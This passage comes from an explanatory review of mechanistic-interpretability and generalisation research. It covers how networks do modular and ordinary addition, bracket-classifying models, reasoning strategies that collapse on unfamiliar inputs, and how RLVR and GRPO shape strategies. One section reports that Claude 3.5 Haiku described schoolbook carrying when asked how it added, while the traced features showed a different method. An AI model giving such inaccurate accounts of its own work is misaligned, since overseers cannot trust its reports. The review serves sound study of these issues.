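The vertical coordinate has the same form, with a sine in the last factor. So all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, at half the total angle. These lines cut the disc into slices, which give the method its name. The network only has to determine which pair of opposite slices contains the midpoint. Doubling the angle then gives the sum. Both sides of the centre give the same answer, because their angles differ by a half turn, which doubles to a full turn.

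The price is that the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The pizza score for a candidate c is therefore the clock score multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

When the two numbers sit opposite each other, this factor is zero. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums differ. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. In the example with p = 7, the pair 5 and 4 has factors of 0.90 at k = 1 and 0.62 at k = 2. The pair 6 and 3 has the same answer, but its factor at k = 1 is only 0.22, so that circle contributes little. The second circle compensates, because the pair's factor at k = 2 is 0.90.

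Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in real networks. They restricted a network with constant attention (attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions) to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. With one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and its errors clustered at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, compared with 100% for a network with ordinary attention, which used the clock method.

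The likely reason is that the clock method has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention makes easy. The pizza method needs only an absolute value, which ordinary neurons can compute. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others used neither method.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* identifies a single algorithm behind both the clock and the pizza, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem says, for example, that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 90 from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. A remainder of 3 on division by 7 leaves several candidates, as does a remainder of 10 on division by 13, but only the number 10 fits both.

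A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to divide by. The paper proposes that each frequency does a looser version of the same job by picking out a group of numbers that lie close together on its circle. Only the correct answer lies near the middle of every group. The paper proves that the number of frequencies needed for the correct answer to score clearly highest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For p = 113, its formula shows that six random frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the correct answer leads by at least a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies in trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks also grew logarithmically.

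This unification is convincing, but it leaves out details that sometimes matter. For example, the pizza description shows that a network will struggle with numbers on opposite sides of a circle, which we couldn't tell from knowing only that it uses several frequencies to narrow down the answer. An earlier unification also went too far. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the Fourier method to other operations, including combining permutations, but later researchers found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions.

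### One algorithm in circuits of different sizes

Zhong and colleagues varied the network's design. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the design fixed and varied the learning rule. They define the learning rule as the way training computes a learning signal for each neuron, plus the optimiser that turns those signals into weight changes. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 31.

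Every learning rule that grokked produced the same Fourier algorithm. Four other rules fitted the training pairs but never grokked, and their accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for 15,000 passes through the data. One of these was sign-SGD, which keeps only the direction of each weight's change.

The rules that grokked differed in how many neurons they used. Sager and colleagues measured this with an effective neuron count, (Σa_j)² / Σa_j², where a_j is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights. The count is 256 if all neurons have equal outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. Standard training with Adam, a common optimiser, gave a count of about 154 in the first hidden layer and left about 84 neurons nearly unused. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the learning signals to be the same size for every neuron, the count rose to about 254 and test accuracy fell from 99.8%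 to 97.6%.

The explanation is that weight decay keeps shrinking each neuron's weights, and a neuron that receives only a weak learning signal can't offset the shrinkage. Sager and colleagues confirmed this by adjusting each neuron's weight decay instead of its learning signal, which spread the computation out just as much. They could also redistribute a finished circuit by switching the learning rule after the network had grokked.

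Circuit size had practical effects. The spread-out networks were more robust to the deletion of random neurons. When researchers removed the least-used neurons first, the concentrated networks stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of their neurons were gone, compared with 20% for the spread-out ones. The concentrated networks also learned subtraction in about 640 passes, compared with 1,540, largely by using neurons that had been idle. A small, neat circuit in a trained network may therefore reflect the optimiser, and doesn't necessarily mean that the task needs only a small circuit.

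Sager and colleagues checked their networks and found that none used the pizza method. This is a little surprising, since their networks had no attention and Zhong and colleagues had found the method in such a case. A possible reason is that constant attention averages the two numbers before any other processing, while Sager and colleagues' networks received them through separate weights. The checks covered only modular addition, so it remains open whether learning rules leave the algorithm unchanged on other tasks.

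### A bag of heuristics

Language models, by contrast, learn ordinary addition, where sums keep growing instead of wrapping round, and they learn it from text alongside everything else. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, found that even a one-layer transformer trained only on ordinary addition didn't use one uniform procedure. It handled the digits in parallel streams, with different algorithms for different positions, and did badly on one rare kind of sum.

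In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four general-purpose language models do arithmetic, using two versions of Llama 3 and the older Pythia and GPT-J. They gave the models short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity recorded on a different problem to see which parts changed the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit they identified this way accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. Within the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5% of the total) were enough.

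Most of these neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern. One was active on subtraction problems whose answer was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or within a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic.

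Patterns like these could be by-products of some other method, so the researchers tested whether the neurons cause the answers. Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fit its pattern from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall further, because each problem also fits several other heuristics. The researchers then chose neurons for each problem, using only the operands and the correct answer to predict which heuristics should apply. Switching off these neurons lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia, switching off 25 of the neurons predicted to matter in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined.

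The researchers also checked Pythia's saved training stages for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced, and found no sign of one. The heuristics accumulated gradually from the earliest stage at which the model was any good at arithmetic, without the sudden switch to a general method that occurs in grokking.

The account is weaker on why models get sums wrong. The failed problems had slightly more applicable heuristic neurons than the successful ones, so the errors don't seem to come from a shortage of heuristics. Those neurons gave the correct answer a somewhat smaller total boost, but that is close to restating that the model got the problem wrong. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they defined the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people can recognise. All four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token, and a model that reads the digits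 separately might work differently.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku and the carried one

A few months later, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. They built a more interpretable stand-in for the model. The stand-in's basic units, called features, are often active for a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features affected which others on the way to the answer.

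Researchers found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 leads to one for sums ending in 5, much like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model combines the two paths and answers 95.

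The two paths together can give the exact answer, though neither can alone. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the correct answer is the one closest to it. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, so the result is still 95. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, with an approximate size in place of one of the remainders.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, including a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict when a measurement would end, and academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, to get the publication year 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So the model reuses the same component wherever it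 needs such a sum, which it couldn't do if it had only memorised individual problems.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they repeated the tracing on the conversation in which Claude gave this explanation, they found that the same features had produced the 95.

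Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without that guidance. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculated, at least when it didn't write out the steps.

Lindsey and colleagues say the tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given and doesn't explain them. The swap experiments support the two paths well, but other mechanisms may contribute to the answer.

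### Carrying as a matter of degree

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a newer model, Qwen3-4B, handles the carry. They gave it 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model reads and writes digits one at a time and starts its answer with the leftmost digit, so it has to anticipate the carry from columns it hasn't written yet.

Wen and colleagues argue that the model represents the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. For a given column, this quantity is the digit total of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits total 14 and the units digits total 11, so the quantity for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. Adding the carry to the hundreds digits, which total 5, gives 6, the first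 digit of the answer.

If the model's estimate of this quantity is slightly noisy, errors should occur mainly when the true value is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues observed this pattern, with errors of one unit spiking near whole numbers and almost vanishing halfway between them. A simple formula that assumes normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, fitted the error rates fairly well (R² = 0.80). By that formula, an error at 1.51 is practically impossible. In 166 + 166 + 166, the value is 1.98, so the model would have about a one-in-three chance of wrongly carrying 2 and writing 5 as the first digit instead of 4.

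They also tested the idea by shifting the model's internal activity along the direction associated with a larger carry. This changed its output to the next digit up, and answers near a threshold flipped after smaller shifts than answers far from one. In a further test, they used simple classifiers to read the column total and the carry from the model's activity, then recombined the two, which got 86.7% of digits right. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column total raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is evidently the weaker part.

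Both this model and Claude 3.5 Haiku seem to combine an exact operation on single digits with a rough estimate of size. But Wen and colleagues relied on classifiers and a compressed map of the model's activity, and did not trace the full circuit. Their results also come mainly from one fairly small model.

### Does a bag of heuristics differ from an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation for arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz similarly reserve the term "principled understanding" for cases where a model stops relying on memorised facts and develops a compact circuit that connects them. They stress that a model can have such circuits and still use cruder heuristics.

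This distinction is harder to draw for the Fourier method, which also adds up many weak signals whose order makes no difference. A single frequency barely separates the right answer from its neighbours, and a single pizza circle gets two thirds of sums wrong. The network is accurate because its frequencies fail on different inputs. The Fourier method also isn't more general in the sense of working on larger numbers, since a network trained modulo 113 has no symbol for 114 and its method covers only 12,769 pairs. A set of heuristics can in principle be just as exact, because a good enough estimate and the correct last digit together determine the answer.

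What sets the Fourier method apart is that a short formula describes it, and one can prove from the formula that the right answer always gets the highest score. Nobody has anything like this for Llama 3. The best available description lists thousands of neurons with their individual patterns, and the only way to find out which sums they get right is to run them. This looks like a difference of degree, in how short the description is and how much follows from it. (Heuristics for comparing quantities, which a later section describes, raise the same issue.)

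A shorter description may also exist that researchers haven't found. Modular multiplication looked disordered until someone analysed it in the right terms, and Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons into categories they picked out by eye. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that language models encode numbers as spirals or with trigonometric functions, which would fit a more orderly method. Nikankin and colleagues think such findings describe only part of a more complex mechanism.

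One way to choose between the rival descriptions is to compare how well they predict mistakes. The continuous carry account does well because it predicts that models are likely to fail on problems such as 166 + 166 + 166. The bag-of-heuristics account has not yet produced a comparable prediction, but the models studied for it read whole numbers as single tokens, so the two accounts have never been compared on the same test.

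## Strategies that appear only on unfamiliar inputs

A model that relies on a shortcut applies one rule everywhere, including outside the training distribution, where the rule fails. A model can also use one strategy on familiar inputs and another on unfamiliar ones. A developer then can't learn about the second strategy from the model's answers in training, no matter how many they check.

### Counting brackets and nesting them

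Li and colleagues trained small networks to classify strings of up to 40 round brackets as "true" or "false". Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.

Half of the training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, as "(())" does, and half satisfied neither, like "(()(". The 1,000 diagnostic strings satisfied only the counting rule. For example, "())(" has two brackets of each kind, but its third bracket has nothing to close. A network therefore accepts all the diagnostic strings if it counts brackets and rejects them all if it checks nesting.

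The 270 networks had one, two or three layers and differed in their number of attention heads, weight decay and random seeds. All were nearly perfect on familiar strings. On the diagnostic strings, 66 networks followed the counting rule perfectly, and 61 of these had only one layer. Only three networks rejected every string, although 28 rejected at least 90%. Many others fell in between.

Another 18 networks followed neither rule. They accepted a diagnostic string if its first bracket was an opening one, and their answers to individual strings were nearly identical. They rejected about 55% of the strings, as expected from this heuristic. Half of all strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets begin with a closing bracket, and that share rises slightly once the properly nested strings, which all begin with an opening bracket, are removed. On the training distribution, the heuristic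 would score only 75%.

### A leftover circuit

All 18 of these networks had one layer and no weight decay. The other 12 one-layer networks trained without weight decay learned to count, as did all 60 trained with it.

Li and colleagues attribute this behavior to a "vestigial" circuit from early training that the networks suppress only on familiar strings. Judging by the first bracket is easy to learn and much better than guessing, but it becomes unnecessary once a network can count. Weight decay would then remove the old circuit.

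Saved models from earlier in training offer some support. Many one-layer networks that ended up counting had earlier rejected about 55% of the diagnostic strings. Where Li and colleagues could check individual answers, the answers almost always matched the first-bracket heuristic. Deeper networks also rejected about 55% at some point in training, but their answers did not match the heuristic.

This evidence is suggestive, but nobody has located the circuit. Li and colleagues compared only stages at which the networks already classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, so the comparison doesn't show that the heuristic ever handled familiar strings.

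A single rule could also produce the same answers without any switch of strategy. Suppose a network accepts a string if the counts match *and* the first bracket is an opening one. This rule makes no mistakes in training, because every correct training string begins with an opening bracket and every incorrect one has unequal counts. On the diagnostic strings the counts always match, so only the first bracket affects the answer, and the network appears to judge by that alone. In this case the network never suppressed the first-bracket check, which was simply redundant during training.

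The two explanations predict different results on strings that have unequal counts and are unfamiliar in some other way. A model that had suppressed the heuristic could use it again and accept some of these strings, while a model using the combined rule would reject them all.

### Attention patterns that predict a rule without producing it

The networks' internal activity on familiar strings helps predict which rule they will follow on unfamiliar ones, though their answers to the familiar strings do not. Li and colleagues looked at attention heads, which control how much a network draws on each earlier position. In some networks, a head active at the end of the string distinguished positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. Among two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the diagnostic strings. However, about a third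 of the networks that rejected most of these strings had no such head.

Depth, width and weight decay alone predicted the rule even better, but only if the predictor had been trained on other networks with the same settings. For new settings, these predictions were no better than chance. Li and colleagues measured the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen non-nesting one. On new settings, this probability was 0.54 for predictors using the settings and 0.73 for those using the heads.

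These heads do not always help a network follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues tested their role by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks whose heads had singled out the offending positions in the diagnostic strings then followed the rule less, as expected if those heads help carry it out. Networks with a more common type of head, which singled out the other positions in those strings, followed the rule more, so this second attention pattern was a sign of the nesting rule but also interfered with it. The researchers conjecture that the pattern is a side effect of learning to nest, or that it malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

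Among 79 networks trained on the question-formation task, attention heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which networks would follow the main-clause rule. However, disabling those heads changed accuracy on the diagnostic questions by less than one percentage point on average.

Spreading attention evenly in the bracket networks lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. A researcher who tested only those strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly matter.

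### Reasoning that gives way to guessing

Language models can also change strategy in their written reasoning. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave a model the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for several inputs that produce that output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 such functions using RLVR. During training, the given outputs had four to six digits, each problem asked for two inputs, and the reward depended almost entirely on whether the answers were correct.

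One of Pang and Wang's functions gives the absolute difference between each digit and the next, and between the last digit and the first. A two-digit input ab produces the output 22 when |a − b| = 2. A model can find such an input by choosing b and calculating a, which gives 20, 31, 42 and so on. Pang and Wang call this derivation. It can also guess whole strings, such as 58 or 91, and run each through the function, which they call enumeration. They had another language model sort the reasoning into these two types, and it agreed with their labels on 96 of 100 examples.

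On six new functions, with the problems otherwise unchanged, the trained model was right about 90% of the time and used derivation in 85% of its attempts. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder in four ways. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the problems asked for three to six answers. The other changes were longer outputs of six to ten digits, longer outputs combined with more answers, and functions that make the string longer or shorter. On all three, the model used derivation in fewer than half of its attempts. Accuracy fell to 6% on the length-changing functions, which were the largest shift. In most failures, the model kept guessing until it ran out of tokens.

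These figures may overstate how often the model used guessing as a strategy, because Pang and Wang classified any attempt that got stuck repeating itself as enumeration, even if it had begun with derivation.

The researchers then trained a second model on an equal mix of the original problems and problems with one-to-one functions, which have exactly one right answer. The added problems were less like the tests, which all asked for several answers. Both models scored about 91–92% on familiar problems. On the length-changing functions, averaged over three training runs, the second model had a 93% share of derivation and 22% accuracy, compared with 48% and 5% for the first. Training on a wider range of the original type of function had no such effect, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement.

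The extra problems almost completely restored the use of derivation on the length-changing functions, but the second model still got most answers wrong. Accuracy rose fourfold while the share of derivation only doubled, so the derivations must also have become more successful. The switch to guessing therefore explains only part of the first model's failure.

It's also unclear how common this kind of collapse is. Pang and Wang chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because the task was at the edge of its abilities. They tried two other models but left them out of the main study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27% on familiar problems after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 98% after just 20 training steps.

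Larger reasoning models show a milder change. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested five of them on the same problems with and without irrelevant material, such as a long passage of Shakespeare before the question. With the Shakespeare passage, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 43% less reasoning on Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

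Models shortened their reasoning mostly by skipping checks they would otherwise have done after reaching a first answer. In one test, the researchers removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B and let the model continue. It stopped reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when it saw only the problem, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text came before the problem. Since the partial reasoning was the same in both conditions, the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

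Rodionov and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller model, Olmo 3 7B, on examples that included irrelevant text. Its reasoning then stayed nearly as long as usual, but its score still fell from 96.1% to 89.8% when 32,000 tokens of irrelevant conversation came before the problem. As with string inversion, the visible form of the strategy was easier to restore than its results.

### Information per step

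Pang and Wang attribute the benefit of one-to-one problems to how much each step of reasoning narrows the search. If Y is the set of possible answers and Y* the set of correct ones, finding a correct answer takes D = log₂(|Y| / |Y*|) bits of information. In the example with output 22, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings are correct, so D is about 2.6 bits and a random guess succeeds 16% of the time. With a one-to-one function, only one string is correct, so D is about 6.6 bits and a random guess succeeds 1% of the time. Calculating a digit from an equation cuts the remaining candidates to a tenth, which provides about 3.3 bits, while a wrong guess eliminates one candidate.

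A reward for the final answer can favour the more informative steps, even though nobody grades them individually. Let p(s) be the probability that the model will eventually succeed after writing the partial attempt s. The credit due to the next token is the change it makes to this probability:

Δp = p(after the token) − p(before the token)

Over a whole attempt, these changes in the chance of success add up to the final reward minus the initial chance. If the chance starts at 0.2 and one step raises it to 0.5, that step gets a credit of 0.3, and the rest of a successful attempt gets the remaining 0.5. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same score, but Pang and Wang prove that, with enough attempts per problem, it pushes the model in the same direction on average as crediting each token separately. One-to-one problems should strengthen the preference for derivation, because guesses hardly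 ever succeed on them.

They tested this idea by making guessing less productive in two other ways. Separately, they cut the limit on each attempt from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and forbade certain digits at certain positions. Both changes made derivation more common on the harder problems, as predicted, but neither matched the overall accuracy of training with one-to-one problems. Derivation also became steadily more common as one-to-one problems went from a quarter of the training mix to three quarters, but accuracy was highest when they made up half. At three quarters, the model made more calculation errors and sometimes gave too few answers, probably because it had less practice at finding several.

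These experiments are evidence that the training problems affect which strategy gets rewarded, but weaker evidence that this effect should be measured in bits. A shorter token limit, for example, cuts off long runs of guesses before they can be rewarded.

The theory also doesn't explain the original collapse. It describes which steps receive credit on training problems, and the first model already used derivation on most familiar problems. Guessing is even less likely to succeed on longer strings, so the theory gives no reason for the model to guess more often on them. Something other than expected reward must determine which strategy a new problem triggers.

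Pang and Wang looked for signs of that choice in the models' internal activity. A simple classifier could use the first model's activity from just before it began reasoning to predict, better than chance, whether it would derive or enumerate. For the second model, the prediction became reliable only after the model had worked through the function's code. They suggest that the first model may start with a strategy already selected, regardless of the problem. But the model had read the whole problem by then, so its early choice may still have depended on the problem. The comparison held the function and the type of test fixed, but not the details of individual problems, such as the target string, and the classifier may have picked up on those.

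Experiments that change the opening words of a model's reasoning give more direct evidence of early commitment. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that making a model begin with "Okay" could prompt it to backtrack and reconsider, which improved performance on one set of arithmetic problems by up to 60%. On factual questions about capitals, models did better with the short, direct reasoning that followed "To". When no opening was imposed, models tended to use the less suitable style in both cases, and their choice depended more on irrelevant wording than on the structure of the problem.

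### A mixture of policies

One way to describe such behaviour is to say that a model contains several complete strategies and that training changes how often it uses each. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, proposed this account. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, developed it further. A policy here is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy responds differently to different kinds of prompt. The model's overall behaviour is a weighted average of its policies:

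π(y | x) = Σ w_i π_i(y | x)

Barzdukas and colleagues analysed an idealised mixture of policies in which the policies stay fixed and reinforcement learning adjusts only their weights. Policy i has a weight w_i proportional to e^(η_i) and earns an average reward of r_i on the training problems, so the mixture earns r̄ = Σ w_i r_i. Training changes η_i at the rate w_i(r_i − r̄), which raises η_i for policies with above-average rewards. In the long run, the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum approaches zero.

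Suppose two policies for string inversion tie on short problems because both derive the answer, but on long problems one still derives it and the other guesses. Training on short problems rewards them equally, so it can't favour the one that always derives. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two policies are equally good, the one that started out more common becomes even more common relative to the other. Rewards on familiar problems can therefore strengthen a strategy that works badly on unfamiliar ones.

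To show the effect in a real network, they first fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions are the same under both labels. After this stage, the model responded as each character about half the time.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Training on B questions had the reverse effect. Since the questions were identical, a loss of knowledge can't explain the refusals. The result also held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

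In another experiment, the labels were years, and the three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions raised accuracy on each year in turn, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. All three policies refused 2027 questions, so choosing among them could not have raised accuracy on that year.

Barzdukas and colleagues describe their models as deliberately artificial. They show that reinforcement learning *can* select between existing policies, but they put the policies there themselves. The account is hard to test in a model where nobody has done this, because whatever the model does, one can suppose that the mixture included a matching policy.

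Describing the model as a mix of two policies with fixed weights is also too simple, because how often it used each policy depended on the prompt. In one variant, one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, instead of using names. After training on B questions, the model always reasoned in Chinese on those questions but sometimes went back to English on A questions.

### Suppressed rules and old habits

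The mixture account can describe both the bracket networks and the string-inverting model, but that doesn't mean the same mechanism is at work. The bracket networks started from random weights, so any older rule they fell back on must have formed during the same training run. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had been through extensive training before Pang and Wang used it, and it may have gone back to habits it already had. (A later section discusses how far reinforcement learning builds new reasoning strategies and how far it amplifies old ones.)

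Both explanations require that a network can stop showing a behaviour while keeping the mechanism for it, and there is good evidence that this happens. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the omitted expansions but kept interpreting them correctly in context for orders of magnitude more training steps.

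The two kinds of forgetting had different causes. Over t steps at learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt, while random fluctuations move it a distance proportional to η√t. If a steady push causes a change, tripling the learning rate should therefore make it happen three times faster; if accumulated noise causes it, nine times faster. Luo and colleagues found that the models' outputs followed the first pattern and their internal representations followed the second. Strong enough weight decay made the representations disappear sooner without affecting how quickly the outputs changed, which fits the proposal that weight decay removes leftover circuits.

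A similar gap appeared in a model pretrained on English and French. It stopped writing French within 100 steps of fine-tuning on English alone, but for a while it could recover the language almost immediately if French text returned to the training data. Because this recovery required further training, it doesn't show that a leftover circuit can resurface when only the input changes.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) comes closer to that situation. It studied Llama and Gemma models after training that discouraged them from following cues in the prompt. Cues still caused some errors, and intervening on the attention heads of the original cue-following circuit corrected 60–91% of them, compared with at most 12% for random heads in the same layers. With two of the training methods, most of the improvement came from layers before the circuit.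 Training seems to have weakened the signal reaching the circuit but left the circuit usable. Most of the remaining errors involved cues that were not in the training data, as would be expected if the circuit were suppressed, but this was also true before the training.

The string-inverting model could plausibly revert to its earlier behavior, because reinforcement learning tends to leave much of the base model intact. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that, at peak performance on the new task, models trained with reinforcement learning retained 15.8 percentage points more of the base model's circuit.

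Pang and Wang report the share of derivation only for models they had trained, so their results can't show whether the guessing came from RLVR or was there before. If the untrained Qwen model already guesses on about half of the length-changing problems, then RLVR taught it to derive on familiar problems and left its guessing on other problems unchanged. If it guesses much less often, RLVR must have made guessing more common on problems that the training never included.

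## Reasoning strategies that reinforcement learning builds or amplifies

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR's outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer, can create new strategies in reasoning models or mostly make the models use their existing strategies more often.

### What both sides accept

The best-known evidence for amplification comes from Yang Yue and colleagues, who in 2025 compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when both had many attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With one attempt per problem, the base model solved 10.3% and the trained model 19.8%. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% and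 the trained model 61.4%.

Abdulsalam and colleagues, who argue that reinforcement learning creates strategies, accept that it does not invent them from nothing. It can only reward attempts that the model produces. The disagreement is about how to describe a base model that has all the pieces of a strategy but almost never puts them together.

### Merged steps in the rewriting experiment

The most detailed evidence that reinforcement learning builds new strategies comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues' experiment with rewriting rules, because they knew everything in the pretraining data and could check every step the model wrote. Each of 20 letters could expand into one to three different strings of two to six letters. No two letters shared a string, so each string could be contracted to only one letter. The pretraining data were random chains of single expansions and contractions, with no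 target to reach.

For the reinforcement learning stage, the researchers graded problems by how far the step-by-step solution exceeded the 256-token limit. Level 1 solutions fit within the limit, level 2 solutions exceed it by one contraction, level 3 solutions by two, and so on up to level 5. Training used levels 1 to 3. The table shows the share of held-out problems, 16 per level, that the model solved before this training.

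| Attempts per problem | All levels | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 11.25% | 50% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 256 | 13.75% | 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 17.5% | 62.5% | 18.75% | 6.25% | 0% | 0% |

The base model must occasionally have skipped steps, legally or not, even though it scored zero at levels 4 and 5. It solved three level 2 problems and one level 3 problem, which is impossible one step at a time within the limit. It also failed on six of the 16 level 1 problems, which need no shortcuts. Its pretraining never involved working towards a target, so some of its failures probably occurred because it hadn't learned to do so.

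Reinforcement learning first made the model better at single contractions. Merged steps, which carry out several contractions in sequence at once, began to increase around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered single contractions by about iteration 12,500. Steps that combined two unrelated contractions, such as going from "dffae" to "bc", became common even later. The model found new merges fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, it was reusing merges from earlier in training for most of its merged steps, instead of depending on a lucky guess for each problem.

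Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by repeatedly fine-tuning it on its own successful attempts. This copy improved faster at first but then levelled off, while the copy trained with GRPO kept improving, especially on the hardest problems. The fine-tuned copy tried many steps that were not in the original rules, but most of them were illegal, whereas a growing share of the steps that GRPO encouraged were legal.

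### Why GRPO can favour legal shortcuts

This difference arose even though neither method checked whether a step was legal. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain it by working out how GRPO treats any feature of an attempt, such as a particular merged step.

Suppose the model makes G attempts at a problem, of which n succeed and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is n/G and the standard deviation is √(n(G−n))/G. GRPO scores each attempt by subtracting the average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. The scores are therefore:

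success: (1 − n/G) ÷ (√(n(G−n))/G) = √((G−n)/n)

failure: (0 − n/G) ÷ (√(n(G−n))/G) = −√(n/(G−n))

Now suppose that k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures contain the feature. Adding up the scores of all the attempts that contain it gives the net push towards the feature:

k⁺√((G−n)/n) − k⁻√(n/(G−n)) = √(n(G−n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n))

The factor in front of the bracket is positive and the same for every feature in a group of attempts. GRPO therefore encourages a feature in proportion to how much more common it is among successes than among failures, and discourages it if it is more common among failures.

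For example, suppose four of 16 attempts succeed. A useful merged step appears in three of the successes and two of the failures, and an illegal step appears in one success and six failures.

| Feature | Share of successes (k⁺/n) | Share of failures (k⁻/(G−n)) | Difference | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful step | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/12 ≈ 0.17 | +0.58 | +4.04 |
| Illegal step | 1/4 = 0.25 | 6/12 = 0.50 | −0.25 | −1.73 |

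Fine-tuning on successes uses only the first column of shares. The model learns to imitate the four successful attempts, one of which contains the illegal step. The six failures that contain the step have no effect.

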